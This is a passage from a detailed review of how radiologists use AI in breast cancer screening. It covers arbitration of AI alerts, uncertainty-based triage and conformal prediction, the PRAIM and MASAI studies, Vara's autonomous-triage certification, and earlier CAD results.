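Earlier mammograms probably account for some of the dismissals. About 75% of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. Google's program didn't analyse earlier images, and the arbitrators knew this. An area that has looked the same for three years is less likely to be cancer, so they had good reason to discount an alert when they saw no change. Some cancers grow slowly, however, and this rule will occasionally fail. When earlier images were available, arbitrators said these had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancers and 60.0% of all arbitrated cases with AI, a small difference. (The paper's discussion section gives 71% for the overruled cancers.)

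False marks may have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. An arbitrator who had just rejected one box on an image may have been quicker to reject the next. Of the 21 arbitrators who completed a survey, 12 said the AI marked too many calcifications, and 15 said they only "somewhat trusted" its information.

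The arbitrators also couldn't tell a strong alert from a weak one, because the display showed only boxes. Warren and colleagues suggest adding a confidence value to each box and stating whether the AI has found a mass or calcifications. The Stockholm radiologists saw scores and still recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged, so a score alone may not be enough. Arbitrators would also need to know how often marks with a given score turn out to be cancer after human readers have cleared the images.

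### When readers know that the first reader was an AI

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers treat a mark differently when told whether a person or an AI drew it. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw boxes drawn either by one of five other radiologists or by Breast-SlimView, a program from the French company Hera-MI, where Tardy works. The source was chosen at random, and the boxes looked the same either way. The second readers were told the source for a random half of the cases. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add their own.

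| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone: sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader alone: specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| After the second reader: sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| After the second reader: specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The AI alone was correct for 74.0% of breasts. The abstract gives its accuracy as 80.8%, but that figure is from after the second readers had reviewed the AI's boxes.

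Second readers mainly removed false alarms when the AI read first, and mainly found more cancers when a radiologist read first. Final accuracy was 85.0% with a radiologist first and 80.8% with the AI first.

The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a human had, after adjustment for whether the first reader was right. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than human errors. That is plausible, but the AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcifications, which a radiologist would rarely mistake for cancer, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

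The label provides cleaner evidence because the readers who saw it were chosen at random. Corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when the second readers knew who had read first. These percentages match 60 and 84 out of 440 readings, so they appear to be shares of all readings in which the AI went first, not shares of its errors. On that basis, the label led to 40% more corrections. Some readers without the label may have guessed that a box around an obviously harmless calcification came from software, which would make the measured effect too small. In the experiment described by Sánchez, by contrast, wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a person.

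The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI, although the radiologists who read first had marked cancers about as often. If the source of a mark had made no difference, the chance that all 13 would come from the AI would be about 1 in 8,000. The true chance is higher because some of the 13 dismissals involved the same woman, but the imbalance is still striking.

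Readers dismissed seven correct marks with the label and six without it, so knowing the source does not seem to have caused these dismissals. On these small numbers, the label helped readers reject false marks without making them reject more correct ones, as calibrated reliance requires.

These readers worked without earlier mammograms and saw far more cancers than they would in screening. Readers in such test sets tend to be more suspicious. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, test-set readers working without AI flagged 59% of examinations, while radiologists had flagged 34% of the same examinations in ordinary screening. Second readers in a clinic might therefore dismiss correct marks more often than these four did.

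### Fewer alerts and better feedback

A programme can make each alert more credible by raising the AI's threshold. When the Hungarian team simulated a stricter threshold for the period of routine use, AI-only alerts fell from 1,186 to 457 but still included 10 of the 11 additional cancers. About 2% of the remaining alerts would have led to a cancer diagnosis, up from about 1%. In Aberdeen, a similar change would have cut the alerts from 1,345 to 896 and also kept 10 of 11 additional cancers. Results from Germany offer some support for this approach. Radiologists there accepted nearly half of the rare alerts they saw after a negative reading, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

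The simulations count only cancers that arbitrators recognised, so they don't show how many of the cancers arbitrators dismissed would have gone unflagged at a stricter threshold. Warren and colleagues also mention recalling women with very high AI scores without arbitration. That would prevent arbitrators from overruling correct alerts in this group, but also from filtering out false ones.

Arbitrators also need to find out which of their dismissals were wrong. NHS services already monitor interval cancers, partly to help staff learn, according to *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers*. They could also record where the AI had placed its marks and why arbitrators had dismissed them. If arbitrators had often dismissed cancers because they saw "no change since the last mammogram", the service could compare how often they gave that reason for healthy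 women, and decide whether to rely on it less.

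## Sorting mammograms into normal, suspicious and uncertain

In the arbitration studies, readers had to judge every AI alert, whether its score was far above the threshold or barely over it. Some developers have instead built software that classifies an examination only when the evidence is strong and leaves the rest to human readers. Clinicians then have fewer AI results to consider and, if the method works, better reason to follow each one.

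### How a program can withhold a verdict

The simplest method sets two thresholds on one score. Examinations below the lower threshold count as normal, those above the upper one count as suspicious, and those in between count as uncertain. Moving the thresholds further apart makes the normal and suspicious labels more reliable but leaves more examinations for people to read.

Another method measures how much the scores from several models differ. If five separately trained networks score a mammogram at 8, 15, 40, 65 and 80 out of 100, their average of about 42 means little, and the program can classify the mammogram as uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from a single network by scoring the same image many times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time.

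Entropy measures uncertainty from a single probability of cancer, *p*:

entropy = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. Probabilities of 10% and 90% both have an entropy of 0.47. With only two possible answers, an entropy limit therefore works like two probability thresholds equally far from 50%.

A true 5% chance of cancer gives an entropy of only 0.29, so the program would classify the woman's mammogram as normal with fairly high certainty, although a Dutch reader would probably recall her. Entropy therefore works better on scores that put borderline recalls near the middle of the scale than on calibrated probabilities.

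None of these methods checks whether a radiologist would do better with the uncertain cases. In learned deferral, developers also train the program on human decisions, so that it hands over the cases people are more likely to get right. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches and found the uncertainty methods promising.

### A worked example of conformal prediction

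Conformal prediction produces a list of the answers that remain plausible for each case. The developer chooses an error rate, α, and the method ensures that

probability that the list contains the true answer ≥ 1 − α,

as *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) sets out. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers set aside cases that they did not use for training, measure how unusual each one looks for its true answer, and use those measurements to set a cut-off for new cases.

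Suppose a program scores mammograms from 0 to 100, and its developers set aside mammograms from 19 women with cancer and 19 without. They choose an error rate of 10%. The cut-off in each group is the score of the woman in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

They rank the women with cancer from the highest score to the lowest, and the 18th has a score of 30, so "cancer" stays on the list for any new woman who scores 30 or more. They rank the healthy women from the lowest score to the highest, and the 18th has a score of 60, so "no cancer" stays on the list for any new woman who scores 60 or less.

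| New woman's score | Answers left on the list | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | No cancer | Normal |
| 30 to 60 | Cancer, no cancer | Uncertain |
| Above 60 | Cancer | Suspicious |

This again gives two thresholds, but now with a known error rate. When a new woman with cancer is ranked with 19 earlier women with cancer, she is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so she has an 18 in 20 chance of ranking high enough to keep "cancer" on her list.

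The developers have to rank women with cancer and women without it separately. If they pooled all women from ordinary screening, a program could label everyone healthy and still be right 99.4% of the time. They also need more cancers to promise a lower error rate, with at least 49 needed for a rate of 2%.

The guarantee holds on average across cases, but not necessarily for each woman. Suppose three-quarters of cancers occur in less dense breasts, where the list includes "cancer" 96% of the time, and the rest occur in very dense breasts, where it does so only 72% of the time. The average is still 90%, but a woman with very dense breasts would have much less protection than that, and her result would not show it.

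Suppose 6 of 1,000 women have cancer and the program puts 600 of the 1,000 in the normal category. If it wrongly puts 10% of women with cancer in that category, about 0.6 of the 600 will have cancer. A woman in the normal category therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, not a 10% chance.

The guarantee also requires that new cases resemble the earlier ones and that cases be independent of one another. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) warns that counting several coughs from one person as separate cases can make the stated coverage misleading. Counting the four images from one mammography examination as separate cases would cause the same problem.

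### Decision referral in old German mammograms

The German company Vara built its software around the two-threshold method. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) calls the approach decision referral. The program clears examinations that it confidently rates as normal. A "safety net" warns radiologists if they are about to pass an examination that the program confidently rates as suspicious. Radiologists decide the rest without seeing any AI result. Vara funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

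They tested it on past mammograms from two screening sites that had contributed no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. They weighted the results to match ordinary screening. In each setting below, the first percentage is the share of cancers that scored above the lower threshold, and the second is the share of healthy women who scored below the upper threshold. Both were measured on earlier data.

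| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone, one threshold | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist, but in the middle setting the AI and radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone on both measures. The AI's AUC was 0.951 on all examinations and 0.982 on those where it was confident. Some of that rise comes from leaving out the middle scores, which would raise the AUC of any useful ranking, so the combined results are stronger evidence than the higher AUC.

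The simulation by Leibig and colleagues still describes an ideal case. They assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result, right or wrong. They also included only cancers that double reading had found, so when one radiologist had missed a cancer, the other had usually caught it. The simulation can't show what happens to cancers that both would miss.

### PRAIM in the German screening programme

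PRAIM tested decision referral in routine practice at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues reported it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The sites screened 463,094 women, and the analysis covered 461,818. The 119 radiologists used standard double reading, with a consensus conference for arbitration.

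Vara's software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It left most others unclassified and assigned a safety-net alert to the most suspicious 1.5%. The alert marked the suspicious area and appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could then change that judgement or reject the alert.

Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. If at least one of them used the AI viewer, the examination went into the AI group, which had 260,739 women. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. In more than half of the AI group, only one radiologist had used the AI viewer.

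Letting radiologists choose their viewer created a serious bias. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group received more than its share of difficult examinations. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly if everyone had used the same viewer.

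Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read each examination, and gave the most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group. The adjustment made a large difference:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
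| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, unadjusted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. The unadjusted figures were about 8% more cancers and 16% more women recalled. The adjusted figures are the better estimate because the two groups had different mixes of women and readers, but the finding of more cancers without more recalls depends on the statistical model.

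The researchers tested the model by looking for an effect where there should be none, and found a difference of 0.8%. The margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so moderate bias may remain. Because of the weighting, the results mainly describe radiologists who used both viewers, not those who always or never used the AI.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which has not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

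### What the German readers did with alerts and normal tags

In the AI group, the safety net covered 3,959 examinations. Radiologists had already judged many of these suspicious, so they saw only 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. As in Stockholm, this high share suggests that radiologists may have accepted too few alerts. Follow-up should show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for cancers. Without the accepted alerts, the second reader might still have noticed some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that radiologists would have missed them is probably too strong.

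The normal tags give the best available evidence on whether readers relax when software calls an examination normal.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group sent no fewer of these women to consensus conferences than the control group did, which suggests that the tag did not make them careless. Yet they found cancer little more than half as often. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Some readers in the control group had also seen the tags in the worklist before switching software, which blurs the comparison. Only the later count of interval cancers can show whether readers in the AI group missed more cancers.

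Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading the tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds for unclassified examinations and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Normal mammograms probably take less time to read anyway, and the study could not measure reading times without the AI viewer.

By another measure, the radiologists relied on the normal tag too little. They recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite the tag and found 20 cancers, so they recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer found. Judging by the Dutch recall data, readers accept about 18 to 35. Eisemann and colleagues simulated clearing all the tagged examinations automatically. In the simulation, the cancer detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower.

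### A separate measure of certainty

Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues had their program give a score for the probability of malignancy and an estimate of its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Verboom explained in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that the malignancy score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident.

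*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* used 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, half to set the two thresholds and half to test them. It compared eight measures of uncertainty and found that the simpler ones worked at least as well as those that used Monte Carlo dropout. The best was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region.

| | Two radiologists | Hybrid |
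|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

These rates are per 1,000 women. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* and The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* print them as percentages, which would mean recalling nearly a quarter of all women and finding cancer in 1 in 15.

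The AI's AUC was 0.96 for examinations in the certain group and 0.87 for those in the uncertain group. The uncertain group had 8.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 9.8 in the certain group. Unlike a split into high and low scores, this grouping did not make "uncertain" a middle level of risk, so a reader should not treat it as a mild warning in a system like this.

The uncertain examinations more often came from younger women with dense breasts. Radiologists also made more mistakes on them, Verboom told Allegretto. Cases passed to radiologists because the AI is uncertain may therefore be difficult for them too.

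If the AI had decided every case, at a setting that found as many cancers as two radiologists, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000. Another comparison used no measure of uncertainty and allowed the AI only to clear low-scoring examinations. Radiologists then had to read 91.1% of examinations to keep cancer detection and recalls at the usual level, compared with 61.9% in the hybrid system. Measuring uncertainty does not explain all of this difference, because the hybrid system also let the AI recall women by itself, and the AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls.

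### Telling readers when to rely on the AI

At the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026, researchers presented a version that advises the reader instead of deciding alone. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes its three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and a negative result is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the software advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

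| | Unassisted | Ordinary AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the report's summary) |
| NPV | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The test set was enriched with cancers, since its NPVs are low and NPVs in ordinary screening are above 99%. If a reader had a sensitivity of 61.7% and an NPV of 66.4%, roughly half the cases must have been cancers, unless the reader's specificity was very unusual. The 94.6% is therefore weak evidence of how safe a "rule-out" result would be in a screening clinic.

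Sensitivity rose by more than 30 points, yet specificity, PPV and AUC did not change significantly. A real increase that large, without more false alarms, would normally raise the AUC too. Perhaps the study was too small to detect changes in the other measures, or the guidance mainly made readers more willing to recall patients. Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

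In the earlier experiments, readers followed many wrong AI suggestions and rejected many correct ones. This design could reduce both errors if the label for each case is reliable. But a wrong label in the rule-out zone could be worse than an ordinary AI error, because the software would have presented the result as trustworthy.

### TRUST and a limit on cancers among dismissed women

Developers usually choose the threshold for dismissing examinations after training a program. In TRUST (Threshold-Recalibrated Uncertainty-Safe Training), Shafie and colleagues made the threshold part of the training.

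Before each pass through the training images, they score a separate set of images and look for the highest threshold at which cancers make up no more than 1% of those dismissed, on a cautious estimate. During the pass, the program incurs a penalty for every cancer image that scores too close to that threshold:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (threshold + 0.10 − score).

If the threshold is 0.20, a cancer image with a score of 0.10 receives a penalty of 0.20, and one with a score of 0.35 receives none. Training therefore pushes the scores of cancer images away from the range that the program would dismiss. Because this shifts the scores, the next pass starts with a new threshold.

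The team tested the finished programs at thresholds meant to keep at least 98% of cancers for human review. On mammograms from Newfoundland and Labrador, TRUST dismissed 19.7% of examinations, compared with 15.5% when the threshold stayed fixed during training. On the public RSNA collection, the figures were 14.3% and 9.9%.

They then used a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate an upper limit for the cancer rate among dismissed women, which was 0.70% in the Canadian data. The published figures imply that TRUST dismissed about 947 women, one of whom had cancer. If the true rate were 0.70%, a group that size would contain between six and seven cancers on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be only 1%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely.

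A limit of 0.70% is not very reassuring for ordinary screening, where only about 0.6% of all women have cancer. Cancer was about four times as common in the test data, so the rate among dismissed women in a real programme would probably be lower. But showing with the same confidence that this rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,600 dismissed examinations with no cancers.

TRUST's ranking was also weak, with an AUC of about 0.72, and it dismissed far fewer examinations than Vara's software tagged as normal. It contributes a training method and an explicit limit, but it is not a program ready for clinics. Shafie and colleagues caution that the limit applies to the cases they tested and does not guarantee future safety. Like the conformal guarantee, the limit describes a group of women rather than any individual in it.

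### Confident errors and large uncertain groups

An uncertain category protects women only if the program's mistakes fall inside it. In the Utrecht test, the hybrid system would have missed one cancer that the original screening had found, not counting cancers that the radiologists had also missed. The AI confidently rated the examination of a 52-year-old woman with calcifications from DCIS as normal, and the first radiologist had not flagged it either. When Verboom's team set the AI to the same specificity as two radiologists, the AI missed 14.6% of all cancers in its certain group, while the radiologists missed 11.1%.

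In PRAIM, the software tagged 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers (1.6%) as normal. The true figure is higher, because both counts exclude cancers that nobody found at screening.

When equipment or the screened population changes, a sorting system can confidently misclassify cases it should have marked uncertain. Kelly and colleagues had to reset the threshold of Google's AI in London because it flagged too many women. Scores that drifted downwards would be more dangerous, because the system would put cancers in the normal group without any visible increase in workload.

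A program can also be too cautious, meeting its accuracy target by rarely giving a definite answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used conformal prediction to forecast early births and came close to its target of including the true answer 90% of the time. But 72.7% of its predictions listed both possible answers, which gives a doctor nothing to act on. Mammography programs leave a smaller share of cases undecided, although Verboom's left 61.9% of examinations to radiologists and Vara's left about 42% unclassified.

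The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of examinations removed, because the AI removes the ones that are quicker to read. In PRAIM's AI group, the average reading time was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for the others. Leaving the tagged ones unread would have cut the number of examinations by 59% but the reading time by about 46%.

The more missed cancers a programme will accept, the more examinations it can leave unread. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated this with 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI had scored from 1 to 10. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as negative halved the reading and lowered cancer detection from 6.1 to 6.0 per 1,000. Treating everything below 10 as negative lowered it to 5.3. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and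 Chae, 2026) reports a later Norwegian study of tomosynthesis, in which sending only high-scoring examinations to radiologists would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

### Separate roles for people and AI

If readers cannot tell when to follow an AI, a screening programme can give the AI and the readers separate tasks. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises an editorial on this approach by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research. They argue that radiologists both disregard AI and depend on it too much, and that a clear division of work would avoid this.

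They propose three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares material such as the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. An AI that clears normal mammograms is an example of the third arrangement.

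When either the AI or a radiologist reads a mammogram, but not both, the AI result can't influence the radiologist, and neither can correct the other's mistakes. The German radiologists found 20 cancers by overruling the normal tag, though with many needless recalls. The programme still has to decide how far to trust the AI, and it does so once for everyone when it chooses the threshold.

Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test these arrangements and publish their results, and they suggest a clinical certification process for AI that goes beyond the FDA's safety review.

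### European certification of reading without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received European certification for "autonomous triage". The AI may report an examination as normal without a radiologist reading it, but at least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate covers only organised screening. Under the EU's medical device rules, the software is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Vara says no other breast AI has this certification.

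The company cites PRAIM as important evidence. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that PRAIM tested a different mode, in which radiologists still read every examination. Only the simulation in that study resembles autonomous triage. It gives a fair estimate of which detected cancers and recalls would disappear, but it can't show how radiologists would read once the easy cases were removed. The remaining examinations in PRAIM contained about 14 cancers per 1,000, more than twice the usual rate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, too, at least one radiologist read each examination.

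Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets the threshold for each site, tracks changes in equipment and daily results, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside fixed limits. ATMON should quickly detect a change in the share of examinations that the AI clears.

A rise in missed cancers would be much harder to see at one site because, as with local audits, the yearly number of cancers is small and varies by chance. If the AI went from clearing one of about 60 cancers to clearing four, the fall in detection would be lost in that variation. Combining data from many sites would help reveal a fault in the software itself. Vara handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, enough to notice a 5% fall in detection across all its sites within a few months. But a fault on one site's new machine could take years to show up in cancer counts.

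Screening programmes across Europe can use autonomous triage if national guidelines allow it. Vara says on its website that programmes will not adopt it immediately and are not meant to, and that the certification allows wider prospective research.

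## Screening trials and registries

Simulations such as the one in PRAIM estimate what would happen to women if clinics relied on the software in a particular way. Researchers have studied actual outcomes by linking American clinics' records to cancer registries and, in Sweden, by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI.

### Older software in American clinics

The FDA approved CAD, the older marking software, in 1998, after promising tests on selected mammograms. Seven American facilities that started using R2 ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002 had these results:

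| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that led to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 but found almost no additional cancers. Sensitivity rose, possibly by chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer.

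NEJM Clinician summarises a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms taken at 90 centres from 1998 to 2006. After centres adopted CAD, their specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and their sensitivity did not change.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found more DCIS with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 compared with 0.9. But among the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, overall accuracy, measured by the area under the relevant part of the ROC curve, was significantly lower with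 CAD (0.84) than without it (0.88). Most American clinics had adopted CAD by then, after Medicare raised its payment for it in 2002, and Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at more than $400 million a year.

Lehman and colleagues discuss two ways CAD could have failed. It may have produced too many false marks. Even if CAD could raise sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, radiologists would have had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer detected. Radiologists may also have relied on the absence of marks. Earlier research had found that they were less likely to judge some visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them.

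Acting on false marks and ignoring marks probably both affected the results. Radiologists at the seven early facilities recalled many more healthy women, so they seem to have acted on false marks. The later results look more like those of readers who had learned to ignore the marks, and so avoided the needless recalls but also missed the benefit. Newer software and the change from film to digital images could also explain why specificity stopped falling.

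The best evidence that readers relied on the absence of marks comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and their specificity was about one percentage point higher with CAD. In the experiments by Alberdi and by Taib, readers using software also missed more unmarked cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. But the 107 radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the comparison was a subgroup analysis. The odds of detecting a cancer were 0.53 times as high with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), so the true effect could be very small.

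### How the MASAI trial used AI

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists first looked at each examination without the AI's marks and could then see them. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which agrees with the 44% reduction in reading reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

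*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the number of women in each group and the number of cancers found at screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
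|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What the "12% reduction" means

MASAI tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since the upper end of the interval was below 1.20, AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

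The trial does not establish a reduction, because the same interval also includes an increase. If 176 per 100,000 women have interval cancers after double reading, the result is compatible with anything from 114 to 208 with AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which correctly describes the trial's counts of 82 with AI and 93 without. Telegraph India made the stronger claim that AI had reduced these diagnoses by 12%. The introduction to Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026) mentions "significant decreases", but the difference was not statistically significant.

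A trial would need about 1,000 interval cancers in its control group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. At the Swedish rate, it would need to enrol more than a million women.

The interval cancers in the AI group also tended to be less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 at stage T2 or above (usually larger than 2 cm), compared with 48. The biggest gap was in cancers other than the usually slow-growing luminal A subtype, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. But Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the biggest one more than one time in ten.

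### The additional cancers found at screening

The evidence that AI helped find more cancers at screening is stronger. Radiologists found 76 more cancers (29%) in the AI group without recalling a larger share of healthy women. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if AI had no effect.

However, much of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

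The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared later, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have harmed the woman. Results from the next screening round would help to distinguish these possibilities, because the AI group should have fewer cancers at that round if AI mainly brings diagnoses forward.

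The interim results gave some reason for concern about overdiagnosis. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. Of the 41 additional cancers, 22 were in situ. Lund University describes the additional cancers in the full trial as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which is more encouraging.

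In the same interim results, 28.3% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 24.8% in the control group. The radiologists therefore seem to have handled false marks much better than those who used early CAD. But modern programs also produce fewer false marks, so better software may explain more of the improvement than better judgement.

### Radiologists who read alone

MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so its results may not apply in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) studied screening with a single reader in 24,543 women in South Korea. Breast radiologists with more than ten years' experience read each examination without AI, then saw the AI's marks and could change their decision. In a simulation,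 general radiologists also read the examinations with and without AI.

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists without AI | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast radiologists with AI | 140 | 1,113 |
| General radiologists without AI | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 1,690 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |

Breast radiologists found 17 more cancers with AI and recalled 13 more women, so they must also have recalled fewer women who did not have cancer. In one published case, a radiologist decided not to recall a woman but changed the decision after seeing an AI mark with a score of 75%. A biopsy found DCIS that had just begun to invade the surrounding tissue.

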